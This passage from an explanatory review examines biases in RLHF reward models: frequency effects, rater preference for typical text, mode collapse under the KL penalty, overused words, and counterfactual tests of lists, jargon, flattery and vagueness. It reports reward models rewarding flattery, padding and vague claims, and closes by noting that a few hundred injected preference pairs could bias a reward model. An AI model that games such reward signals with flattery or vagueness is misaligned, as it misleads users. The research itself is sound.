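The programs that divide text into tokens generally give frequent words their own token and split rare words into pieces. A regression on single tokens therefore leaves out most rare words and mainly compares very common words with moderately common ones. The effect could be stronger or weaker across the full range of English words.

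One-word answers are also unlike the responses that reward models usually score. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) argues that single words need no learned reward and are better scored with a simple check, such as an exact match with a known answer. No such check exists for a question about the greatest thing ever, but the argument is a reason to doubt that scores for isolated words carry over to paragraphs.

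Still, a reward model can score a one-word answer sensibly. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes a model specially trained to give coherent scores partway through a response. For the question "What is the capital of Italy?", it scored "Rome" above "It is Rome" and "Rome, also known as The Eternal City". This is one example, and the question has a single correct answer, unlike a question about the greatest thing ever.

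### Comparison with human rankings

The researchers compared the ten models with people on a different set of items. EloEverything is a website that shows users two topics drawn from Wikipedia, with pictures, and asks "Which do you rank higher?" It combines the answers using the Elo system from chess, which, like the Bradley–Terry model, turns the results of paired contests into a score for each topic. The data cover 1,805,124 comparisons of 7,530 topics by 12,515 users. The researchers had each reward model score every topic as an answer to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" and compared the model's ranking with the human one.

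They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation equal to the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.29 between a reward model and the human ranking, ranging from 0.22 to 0.39, and 0.55 between two reward models. Ignoring ties, a reward model and the human ranking put about 64% of pairs in the same order, and two reward models did so for about 78%. Unrelated rankings would agree on 50%.

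The models ranked some terms very differently from people. People ranked "Universe" first, but the models ranked it 320th on average. "Electronics" was 78th for people and 3,966th on average for the models. Five models put "Unconditional love" first, but one chose "Sports bra" and another *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a 1979 book about minds and mathematics. People ranked "Black people" about 200th, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. The researchers suspect that such terms appear too often in the unsafe or rejected responses in the training data.

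These figures show that the models agree poorly with this group of people, but they are not evidence of popularity bias. Rankings can differ for many reasons, and the comparison doesn't measure how common or well known each topic is. The models placed "Universe" and "Electronics" lower than people did, although neither topic is obscure. A test for popularity bias would check whether the models overrate better-known topics in particular, for example by relating the gap between the two ranks to how many people read each Wikipedia page.

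The human ranking is also an imperfect standard. EloEverything's users are volunteers who may not represent the public, and choosing which of two pictured topics to rank higher is a different task from naming the greatest thing ever. Topics appeared in 479 comparisons on average, but "Evolution" had 3,195 and the rapper Mac Miller had 6. An Elo score based on six comparisons is mostly noise, which lowers the correlation with any other ranking. The site's data do not identify individual users, so the researchers could not split them into two halves and see how well one half predicts the other. A τ of 0.29 would look much better if the two halves agreed only slightly more than that.

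The stronger agreement between reward models does not mean they are more accurate, since models with the same ancestry or training data can share mistakes. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) compares how five open reward models, including one of the ten, and a model based on explicit rubrics rank the same responses. The researchers caution that closer agreement with existing reward models is not necessarily desirable.

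### Leakage from the base model

The researchers suggest that the frequency effect comes from the base model. Developers usually make a reward model by training an existing language model further on preference data. The language model has already learned how common each word is, and some of that knowledge may carry over into the scores. The researchers borrow Zajonc's term "mere-exposure effect" for the result and say that it needs more work. They did not test the mechanism, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

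If leakage occurs, training a policy would compound it. Suppose a reward consists of a quality score q plus a small amount a × log p, where p is the response's probability under the starting model. Putting this into the formula for the optimal policy gives

policy ∝ p^(1 + a/β) × exp(q / β)

If a is 0.05 and β is 0.1, the exponent on p is 1.5. If one of two equally good answers was ten times as probable as the other before training, it becomes about 32 times as probable afterward. Yet the leaked term raises the common answer's reward by only 0.115 relative to the other's, which corresponds to a 53% chance that a rater would choose it. The KL penalty already keeps the policy close to the starting model, so leakage would count the same familiarity twice. The researchers did not measure this interaction, but they suggest that the effect may contribute to the generic style of many chatbots.

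An appendix to the 2025 study lists the words that base models consider most likely to come next after the question. The Gemma models' lists include "God", "Pizza" and "Chocolate", none of which ranks near the top for the reward models. "The" leads most of the base models' lists, because it is a natural way to begin a longer sentence, but it is also missing from the top of the reward models' lists. Any leakage is therefore partial, and preference training has overridden much of the base models' predictions.

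A simpler explanation than leakage is that raters prefer common words and the reward model learned this from them. If the frequency slope comes from leakage, it should shrink as developers add preference data, but if it comes from raters, it should persist or grow. Christian and colleagues trained reward models on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons and found that other traces of the base model fade with more data. They did not retest word frequency, but they have published their trained models, so others could do so.

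### Longer responses

No one has yet replicated the frequency result on full-length responses. The 2025 study did test longer strings on one of the ten models, starting from a string and repeatedly swapping tokens to raise or lower its score. Code scored low at these lengths too, and replies stressing the subjectivity of the question scored high. Christian and colleagues cite these searches as preliminary evidence that the one-token findings carry over to longer text. However, the searches did not examine word frequency, and many of the highest-scoring strings were ungrammatical and full of emojis, unlike typical responses.

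*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports the nearest test on ordinary responses. It used 2,400 prompts, each with one response that raters had chosen and one they had rejected, and correlated each response's reward with how likely the response was under one language model relative to a panel of other models. Text that is equally likely under all the models gets no credit on this measure, so it picks up a particular model's style but removes the general familiarity that word frequency is meant to capture.

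*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) supplies the human ratings that the vocabulary study lacked. People and reward models scored the same full-length responses, and the reward models often gave substantially different scores to responses that people considered comparably good. The researchers also calculated each response's probability under a language model, but they compared it with the human ratings, not the rewards. Regressing reward on probability while holding the human rating fixed would come much closer to testing popularity bias than any ranking of single words.

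## Helpfulness ratings and typical text

People who rate chatbot answers may prefer familiar wording, and a reward model that accurately predicts their ratings would then score it higher too. Zhang and colleagues looked for this preference in human ratings to explain mode collapse, in which a trained model gives nearly the same answer each time although many good answers exist. Their example is a chat model that kept returning the same pun about coffee. They propose that raters slightly prefer typical text and that training magnifies this preference until the alternatives almost disappear.

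### Typicality in human ratings

They write the reward as

r(x, y) = usefulness(x, y) + α × log p(y given x) + noise(x)

where p is a base model's probability for response y, so log p measures typicality and α is the weight that raters give it. The noise depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when someone compares two responses to the same prompt. If α is positive, the more typical of two equally useful responses gets the higher reward.

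To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and calculated each response's average log-probability per token under two large base models. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model that predicts which response raters found more helpful from the difference between the two responses' averages. They also fitted the model to all 28,283 pairs, with the difference in correctness as a second predictor. The last column of the table converts the odds ratios into the chance that raters found a response more helpful when it was one standard deviation more typical than the other response.

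| Base model | Pairs | α (standard error) | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B Base | Equal correctness | 0.57 (0.07) | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B Base | All, adjusted for correctness | 0.46 (0.05) | 64% |
| GLM 4.5 Base | Equal correctness | 0.65 (0.07) | 60% |
| GLM 4.5 Base | All, adjusted for correctness | 0.49 (0.05) | 65% |

All four estimates are many standard errors above zero, and the two base models give similar estimates. In the full set, α is lower but the chance of winning is higher, because the gaps in typicality are larger. For Llama, the published figures imply that the gap has a standard deviation of about 1.3 in the full set and 0.6 in the equal-correctness pairs. Responses that differ in correctness therefore also tend to differ more in typicality, which suggests that typicality may carry some information about quality.

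An appendix extends the test to four more datasets and five smaller base models. For 2,500 pairs from each dataset, the researchers counted how often the preferred response also had the higher base-model probability.

| Dataset | Who judged | Preferred response more typical (range across base models) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI TL;DR (summaries) | People | 51.6–56.4% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5–60.2% |
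| HelpSteer 2 | People | 56.2–60.8% |
| Skywork Preference | Mixed | 58.8–61.7% |

With 2,500 pairs, the margin of error is about two percentage points, so only the lowest figure is indistinguishable from 50%. The direction is consistent, but most of these datasets have no separate correctness rating, and the test did not control for quality in any of them. If better answers are usually more typical, these rates would exceed 50% even with unbiased raters. The UltraFeedback figure also reflects a language model's ratings rather than human ones.

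### Equal correctness is not equal usefulness

The HelpSteer test has only a narrow control. If the clearer of two correct explanations is also more predictable to a base model, the regression attributes raters' whole preference for it to typicality. HelpSteer also contains ratings of coherence, complexity and verbosity, and adding them as predictors would show how much of α remains.

Matching on correctness could also hide part of the bias. People tend to rate repeated statements as truer, so raters may have given familiar-sounding answers higher marks for correctness as well as helpfulness. Of two responses with the same correctness rating, the more typical one would then be slightly less correct. So α could overestimate or underestimate the bias, though real differences in clarity seem the more serious problem. A cleaner experiment would give raters the same content in two wordings, one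 more typical than the other, and check separately how well they understood each.

The researchers trained no reward model for this test, so α measures people's preference, not a model's. A reward model fitted to enough of the same ratings should reproduce the preference, but its α could differ. It could be lower if the network misses a weak signal, or higher if the base model's word probabilities influence the scores, as the single-word results suggest they might. *One Bias After Another* describes another possible source of bias, the familiar phrasing of the language models that wrote many of the answers in preference datasets. Repeating the regression on a reward model's scores for the same 6,874 pairs would show whether its α is higher or lower.

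### How a mild preference becomes one answer

A typicality term has the same effect on a policy whether raters supply it or it leaks in from the base model. If training starts from that base model, the optimal policy raises the starting probabilities to a power, γ:

policy(y given x) ∝ p(y given x)^γ × exp(usefulness(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which raises the share of answers that were already likely and lowers the rest.

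Suppose a base model knows three equally good jokes about coffee and tells them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, γ is 3. Cubing the three probabilities gives 0.216, 0.027 and 0.001, and dividing each by their sum, 0.244, shows that the trained policy tells the jokes about 88.5%, 11% and 0.4% of the time. The chance that a user who asks twice gets the same joke both times rises from 46% to 80%.

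To overcome this and become as frequent as the first joke, the third joke would have to be more useful by (α + β) × log 6, or about 0.54. With that gap, 63% of raters would choose it over the first if familiarity played no part. Without the typicality term, a gap of 0.18 would be enough, which corresponds to 54% of raters.

The size of γ is much less certain than its direction. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, which is the average multiplied by the number of tokens. For responses of the same length L, the estimated α therefore has to be divided by L, which gives γ = 1 + α / (βL). Without this correction, α = 0.57 and β = 0.1 give a γ of 6.7, and the first joke would make up 99% of the answers. With it, γ is about 1.3 if the jokes are 20 tokens long, and the shares are 66%, 27% and 7%.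 At that length, γ would be 3 if β were about 0.014. At 200 tokens and a β of 0.1, γ is only 1.03.

Typicality still affects long responses. Being one standard deviation more typical than another response adds about 0.35 to a response's reward, which multiplies its relative odds by about 33 at a β of 0.1. But this is small compared with how much the starting model's probabilities for long texts already differ.

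The formula also assumes that training starts from the base model. Developers usually first train the base model to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and apply the KL penalty relative to the fine-tuned model. The policy is then proportional to the fine-tuned model's probability times p^(α/β), so it is no longer p raised to a single power. Raters favour what was common in the base model's training text, while the penalty pulls the policy towards what was common in the example answers.

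### Collapse with unbiased raters

A policy could lose variety even if raters had no preference for typical text. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the KL penalty distorts preferences even when the reward model captures them perfectly. Their standard is preference matching, which means that on questions without a single correct answer, a policy should give each answer as often as people would choose it. The probability of an answer would then be exp(r), where r is its reward, divided by the sum of exp(r) over all answers.

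Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, and the starting model gives A 80% of the time and B 20%. The raters' odds for A are 1.5 to 1 and the starting model's are 4 to 1. At β = 1 the optimal policy's odds are the product of the two, 6 to 1, or about 86% for A and 14% for B. If the starting model had instead given A only 20% of the time, the policy's odds would be 0.375 to 1, and it would give A about 27% of the time. At this β, the policy shifts away from the raters' 60/40 split toward the answer the starting model favored, even when most raters prefer the other one.

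Lower values of β also exaggerate the raters' majority. At β = 0.1, A makes up 99.6% of the policy's answers when training begins from the first starting model and 94% when it begins from the second. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically use a β between 0.01 and 0.1. If raters split 80/20 and the starting model gives both answers equally often, a policy trained with a β of 0.1 gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time.

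In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the policy virtually ignores minority preferences. If the starting model gives almost all the probability to one of two answers, only a very large reward can change that. The researchers drew pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and found that the models usually gave nearly all the probability to one response in a pair, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect this happens because the responses differ in length, and each extra token lowers a text's probability.

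That finding is weaker evidence of lost opinions than it looks, because thousands of differently worded responses can express the same view. A model may assign one exact text a far higher probability than another and still express the two texts' views equally often.

### The matching regulariser

Xiao and colleagues then asked what penalty would produce preference matching. They started from a general objective, the sum over answers of π × (r + R(π)), where π is the policy's probability for an answer and R is the unknown penalty. At the optimum, r + R(π) + πR′(π) must be the same for every answer, or moving probability between answers would improve the objective. Preference matching requires r to equal log π plus a constant. Together these conditions give

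R(π) + πR′(π) = −log π + constant

The left side is the derivative of πR(π). Integrating gives R(π) = −log π, plus terms that do not affect the optimum. The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its answers. The matching regulariser therefore adds the entropy, with a weight of one, to the average reward. The KL penalty also contains an entropy term, but it adds β times the average log-probability under the starting model, which favours answers that model was already likely to give.

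Used directly, the matching regulariser led to bad text. It raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable each token is, from about 7 to 2,344 in OPT-1.3B. Nearly all possible strings are gibberish, and the reward model had never learned to score them properly, so nothing stopped the entropy term from spreading probability over them. The researchers therefore kept the KL penalty for responses whose probability under the starting model was below a threshold, and used the matching regulariser for the rest. This works better, but the KL penalty can still apply to a sensible answer that is unlikely under the starting model.

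Xiao and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B on a public dataset of 112,000 preference comparisons and measured how far each policy's split between two responses diverged from the reward model's, with zero being a perfect match. At β = 1, the revised method cut this divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 in Llama-2-7B. In OPT-1.3B, its best result was 0.68, compared with 1.16 for the KL penalty. The Llama policy's average response also grew from 108 to 254 tokens, and its entropy, the paper's measure of diversity, fell from 1.05 to 0.79. By that measure, the policy gave less varied answers even though it matched preferences better.

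Slocum and colleagues tested whether such a change makes text more varied. Their method gives entropy its own weight η and leaves β on the starting model's log-probability, so the optimal policy is proportional to the starting probability raised to the power β/η, times exp(r / η). The ordinary KL penalty is the case where η equals β. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the ordinary penalty kept writing stories about a doctor called Amelia. With η at twice β, names, genders and family relationships varied more and the text stayed mostly readable, whereas making sampling more random produced many non-words.

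The best results came well short of full preference matching, and quality fell when η was high. One reason may be that raters disagreed in 37% of cases in the dataset, and many of these disagreements are probably mistakes. If so, exaggerating the majority preference averages out errors, as a vote does. Losing some minority answers is then useful, provided the minority is wrong and doesn't just have a different opinion.

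The opposite correction, described in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), raises the reward of good but improbable responses until all good responses are equally likely at the optimum. In the joke example with β = 0.1, the 30% joke needs an extra 0.07 and the 10% joke an extra 0.18. If the reward model also includes a typicality term with α = 0.2, those bonuses are too small, and the policy still produces the jokes about 78%, 20% and 2% of the time.

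### Separating the two explanations

The two accounts are closer than they seem. If training starts from the base model, putting Zhang and colleagues' reward into the KL-penalised objective gives

average of [usefulness + (α + β) × log p] + β × entropy

The α in front of log p comes from the raters, and the β comes from the penalty. Either could make a policy keep telling the same joke, so telling their effects apart requires changing one while holding the other fixed.

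The simplest test is to change β, because the penalty alone keeps equally useful answers in their starting proportions whatever its strength. With the penalty alone, the three jokes would stay at 60%, 30% and 10%. If raters also favour typical text with an α of 0.2, the shares would be about 70%, 25% and 5% at β = 0.4, and 88.5%, 11% and 0.4% at β = 0.1. An experimenter could train several policies on one reward model with different values of β and check whether the common answers gain share as β falls. Equally useful answers are hard to find, but synonyms and arbitrary choices, such as a random US state, come close.

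An experimenter could also train a policy on the same ratings with the matching regulariser, which removes the starting model's term. Any remaining preference for typical answers among equally useful ones would have to come from the reward model. Xiao and colleagues' divergence cannot detect such a preference because it compares the policy with the reward model, whose scores would already include any bias from the raters. A third experiment could keep β fixed and rebalance the preference data so that the preferred response is the less typical one in half the pairs. If repetition fell sharply, the ratings would be a large part of the cause. Neither group ran these experiments.

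Both accounts leave out much of the collapse, which happens before preference training. Zhang and colleagues measured how much repeated poems differed in meaning, from 0 to 100%, at each stage of training the open model Tulu 3. The score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Most of the drop came from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, although DPO then roughly halved what was left.

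Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found the same in Olmo 3, another open model family, averaging over 15 tasks. The version fine-tuned on reasoning written by two other models lost 62% of the base model's diversity in fine-tuning and 4% in DPO. The version fine-tuned on more varied example answers lost 38% and then 23%. GPT models had judged some of its preference pairs, so the 23% loss does not reflect human taste alone. A third version, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning without example answers or preference pairs, kept 93%. On story writing, the two fine-tuned versions lost about 63% of their diversity, but a language-model judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

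Mode collapse is also avoidable. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) compared how often two answers from the same model match and how often two people's answers match. For three of four chat models, answers matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as survey respondents' answers did. For programming problems, the researchers measured how similar two solutions were, and the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model's solutions varied more than human programmers' solutions. Fine-tuning on enough human answers brought the ratios close to 1. The researchers distinguish this kind of error, which shrinks with more data, from the effects of rater typicality and the KL penalty, which persist however many preferences developers collect.

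### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no retraining, which they call verbalized sampling. The user asks the model for five jokes with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. They reason that a collapsed model returns the most likely reply to any request, which is one particular joke for "tell me a joke" but a varied list for a request for a distribution. They prove that such a list can represent the base model's distribution exactly, but the proof assumes that the trained model can still report the probabilities accurately.

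They compared it with direct requests and with asking for a list of five answers without probabilities. The table gives the average diversity score across models. The brackets show ratings by 30 people per task, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One at a time | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4% (1.90) | 18.3% (2.07) | 21.9% (2.39) |
| Stories | 22.2% (2.74) | 29.6% (2.76) | 34.7% (3.06) |
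| Jokes | 30.0% (1.83) | 58.8% (2.93) | 62.5% (3.01) |

For jokes, most of the gain comes from asking for several answers at once, and the probabilities add little. The probabilities matter more for poems and stories, especially to human raters. The method lowered writing quality somewhat, though less for larger models.

Independent work supports the idea that models can describe a distribution better than they can sample from it. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), most general-purpose models came closer to the distribution of human answers when asked to state it than when prompted repeatedly for individual answers. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B gave almost no variety when asked repeatedly for a single flight destination, even at a high sampling temperature, but gave a detailed spread when asked once for a distribution.

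Verbalized sampling does not remove popularity bias, however. When Zhang and colleagues asked directly for a US state, they got California 95% of the time. With verbalized sampling, the probabilities given were close to how often each state's name appears in a large collection of training text, so frequently mentioned states still came up more than others. The method undoes the extra sharpening but leaves the base model's bias toward common answers.

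In Tulu 3, verbalized sampling brought diversity after DPO back to about two-thirds of the base model's level, compared with 24% for direct requests. This is little evidence about the cause of the collapse, since the method would work whether raters, the KL penalty or the example answers had narrowed the model. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss can't be fixed only by changing how the model is used, but the change they tested was suppressing the model's reasoning before it answered, not asking for a distribution.

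## Overused words, lists and flattery

Typicality is a single score for a whole response, but raters may also react to particular features, such as a fashionable word, a bulleted list or a compliment. The best-known example is "delve", which scientists began using far more often after ChatGPT's release, along with "underscore", "intricate" and many other words. A reward model may favour such features as much as people do, more than people do, or even when people do not favour them at all. Distinguishing these cases requires testing people and models on similar texts.

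### Whether raters like the words that models overuse

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts for words whose use jumped between 2020 and 2024, excluding words like "omicron" whose rise had an obvious cause. They kept the 21 words that ChatGPT-3.5 also used more than human authors did. These words were far rarer in news text, Wikipedia and other abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing, so the model was probably not just repeating its training text. They also checked a popular theory that "delve" came from raters who speak Nigerian English, and found no variety of English in which the 21 words were especially common, although their samples of most varieties held only about a million words.

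Juzek and Ward then asked 201 people in India to choose between two abstracts of the same paper, one with several overused words and one with none. In the 15 pairs where "delve" appeared in the opening sentence, participants chose the abstract without it about 58% of the time. In the other 15 pairs, they chose the abstract with the overused words about 52% of the time, not significantly different from chance. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already recognised "delve" as a mark of chatbot writing. The test may also have made the other words less appealing, because the researchers had told ChatGPT to insert them whether or not they fitted.

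In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) gave the first halves of 9,853 abstracts from 2020 to two 3-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 and had each continue the text. One was the base model, and the other, Llama Instruct, had also gone through fine-tuning and preference training. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in Instruct's, while "underscore" appeared 4.3 and 124.9 times. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and all but one of those words were also more frequent in its text than in the original, human-written second halves.

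To test whether people like these words, the researchers had Instruct write 500 short abstracts for each of 50 papers. They scored each abstract by adding up its Instruct-favoured words, giving more weight to words whose use had grown more. For 30 papers, they paired a high-scoring abstract with a low-scoring one of about the same length. They had already discarded every abstract containing "delve" or another notorious word, so that suspicion of those words would not affect the result.

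The 400 participants came from countries in the Global South where English is an official or widely used language, because AI companies often hire raters there. Nine in ten were from Africa, and their average age was 30. The researchers excluded nearly half of them, mostly for failing attention checks, which left 4,039 ratings. Participants chose the abstract with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time.

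The effect is small, and the evidence for it is weaker than the reported significance (p < 0.01) suggests. The main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each person gave up to 20 of them. A second analysis allows for differences between people and between pairs, but it tests the 52.4% against zero when it should test it against 50%. The published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be between 49% and 55%.

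"Nuanced", the word whose use had grown most, also went against the trend. Participants chose the high-scoring abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward did not plan this comparison and say that it needs more data. One possible reason is that "nuanced", like "delve", had become conspicuous by the time of the experiment.

Even a slight preference could matter, because training a policy amplifies it. A 52.4% preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.1, which makes the favoured abstract 2.6 times as likely when β is 0.1 and about 120 times as likely when β is 0.02.

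The comparison between Base and Instruct does not show that preference training caused the overuse, however, because Instruct also learned from example answers (supervised fine-tuning). Juzek and Ward say that no difference between the two versions other than preference training is known to cause overuse. *The One-Word Census* (2026), which collected one-word answers to 96 prompts from three open models at each stage of training, casts doubt on this. In all three, the largest shift towards the answers of 105 other language models came during supervised fine-tuning. One widely shared word became a common top answer only at that stage, and later preference training and reinforcement learning reduced its use. One-word answers differ from word choice in an abstract, but Karouzos and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning can cause most of a model's loss of variety.

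Evidence from other languages also fits either stage. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) reports that chat models overuse words with similar meanings across languages. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) points out that if models learned this habit from mostly English data after their initial training, they would be expected to use translations of the words they overuse in English. Both example answers and preference data are mostly English.

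Juzek and Ward's participants resemble professional raters in age and region, but not in working conditions. The researchers cannot say whether age, dialect, region or the task explains the preference. They suggest that people who skim unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality. If so, the same raters might not want those words in text they had to read closely. Most criticism of "delve" has also come from the Global North, so the people who trained the models and their critics may have different tastes.

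### Following fashions and creating them

Almost all of the 21 words in the 2024 study were already becoming more common before ChatGPT's release. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found a moderate rise in AI-associated words in unscripted speech and suggested that models may amplify changes already under way. Juzek and Ward add that professional raters tend to be young, so models may be spreading a younger generation's vocabulary. If raters liked these words because they were in fashion, a reward model that copied them would have something close to a recency bias. To test this, researchers would need to compare rising words with equally formal words whose use is steady, which neither study did.

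Training can also create new verbal habits. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT increasingly used goblins and gremlins in its metaphors. Use of "goblin" rose 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the habit to a reward signal designed to encourage playful language in an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, this signal scored outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other outputs for the same task. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". OpenAI argues that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly.

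The habit spread beyond that personality. As mentions of goblins became more common in Nerdy outputs during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in outputs without the Nerdy instructions. Some model outputs containing the words then became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which created a feedback loop like those in recommender systems. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause.

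Many of the older marker words have since become less common. Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, searched 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI for 80 terms associated with language models and found that the use of 30 of them fell in 2025. The table shows the share of articles that contained four of the terms.

| Word | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
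|---|---|---|---|---|
| underscore | 0.8% | 2.9% | 11.7% | 21.0% |
| nuanced | 0.9% | 2.1% | 6.7% | 8.2% |
| intricate | 1.7% | 6.2% | 13.5% | 10.7% |
| delve | 0.5% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 2.1% |

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,484 common words in 2.5 million papers and found 796 that surged after 2022 and only 71 that rose and then dropped. Fading is much more common among the words on Thelwall and Kousha's list, most of which people already associated with AI. This suggests that words tend to fade once readers notice them, though the two studies also define a decline differently.

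Writers may be deleting the notorious words, but newer models have also abandoned some of them, including "delve" and "intricate", according to *Beyond Via* (2026). In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), a detector trained on GPT-4's rewrites of scientific text caught only 0.2% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, and detectors generally did worst where vocabulary had changed most between versions. These findings do not show whether raters' taste has changed, because a developer can also filter words out of the training data, as OpenAI did with "goblin".

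Bekkerman and colleagues also found 199 words in decline, including plain ones such as "good" and "happen". A simple preference for common words, which the single-word test suggested, would make such words more frequent. Some reward models may favour formal wording instead. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to propose reasons why a reward model preferred one response to another. They tested each reason by adding the feature it named to the losing response and removing it from the winner, then checking whether both scores moved as predicted. One open reward model favoured polished wording for the same content, such as "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%" over "You can expect around 70% accuracy".

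### Changing one feature at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used similar rewrites to compare reward models with people. They tested length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they built counterfactual pairs of responses that ideally differ only in that feature. GPT-4o first rewrote a response to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared these two rewrites instead of using the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both versions.

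They scored the pairs with four open reward models, all trained on the same large collection of preference data, Skywork. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority decided. Most judges were online workers in the United States and Britain, but the researchers judged vagueness themselves because the questions required technical knowledge. The study uses two measures:

skew = share of pairs in which the model scores the version with the feature higher

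miscalibration = share of pairs in which the model and the human majority choose differently

A model can match people on skew and still be badly miscalibrated. If the model and the raters each choose the flattering version half the time, but never in the same pairs, both have a skew of 50%, but miscalibration is 100%. The table shows the average skew of the reward models, the skew of the human majority and how much the three judges agreed, counting a unanimous vote as 100% and a two-to-one vote as 67%.

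| Feature | Reward models' skew | People's skew | Agreement among judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists and structure | 89.5% | About the same | 80.7% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | 71.9% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | 77.3% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower | 85.7% |
| Flattery | Slightly below people's | About 50% | 74.1% |

Three people who voted by tossing coins would agree 75% of the time on this measure. The judges did no better on length or flattery, although the comparison is rough because they could also vote for a tie. The reward models' miscalibration of 40.6% on flattery may therefore be due more to the judges than to the models. On vagueness, the judges agreed well with each other, but the models disagreed with them in more than half of the pairs. Miscalibration was also above 50% for jargon. If a model and a human majority chose independently at the rates in the table, they would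 disagree about 49% of the time, so the models' choices on jargon bore almost no relation to people's.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how well each feature predicted the choices in these pairs. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was +0.36 for one strong reward model's choices and −0.12 for people's. The human average combines opposing preferences, since people liked lists but disliked jargon and vagueness. Still, the model relied on these features much more than people did.

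To look for the source, the researchers examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork training data. When only one of the two answers used a list, raters chose the one with the list 65.5% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model that learned exactly this preference would score the list about 0.64 higher in every pair of otherwise equal answers, so its skew would be 100%. Because skew ignores the size of the gap, the reward models' 89.5% skew is compatible with their having learned raters' preferences accurately.

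Jargon had a mild advantage in the training data, winning 54.4% of such pairs, but people rejected it in the new test. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people notice a feature more when it is isolated than when it occurs alongside other differences, as it does in ordinary data. Raters may, for instance, have chosen expert answers that happened to contain technical terms, and the reward models then learned to score the terms highly. For length and vagueness, people's preferences were about the same in both sets of pairs, so there is no simple explanation in the training data for why the models favored padding and vague claims.

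### A few hundred biased examples

Bharadwaj and colleagues studied finished reward models, so they could only infer the effect of the training data. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, changed the training data and measured the result. They started with up to 71,600 preference pairs and removed those containing the format they wanted to study. They then added a small number of pairs in which the two responses were identical except that the preferred one used a list or bold text. Finally, they tested each trained reward model on 200 new pairs that differed only in that format.

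| Biased pairs added | Chose the list | Chose the bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

Adding 0.7% of list-favouring data, at most about 500 pairs, raised the reward model's preference for lists from 50% to 77.5%, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Most of the change came from the first 100 or so pairs. One likely reason is that the cleaned data contained no other evidence about lists. In the added pairs, only the list could explain the choice, and the response with the list was always preferred.

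Ordinary preference data are less extreme. They contain many lists, which win more often than they lose, and the answers being compared also differ in content. The experiment shows how easily a developer or saboteur could bias a reward model, but not how strong a bias an equally small imbalance in ordinary data would produce.

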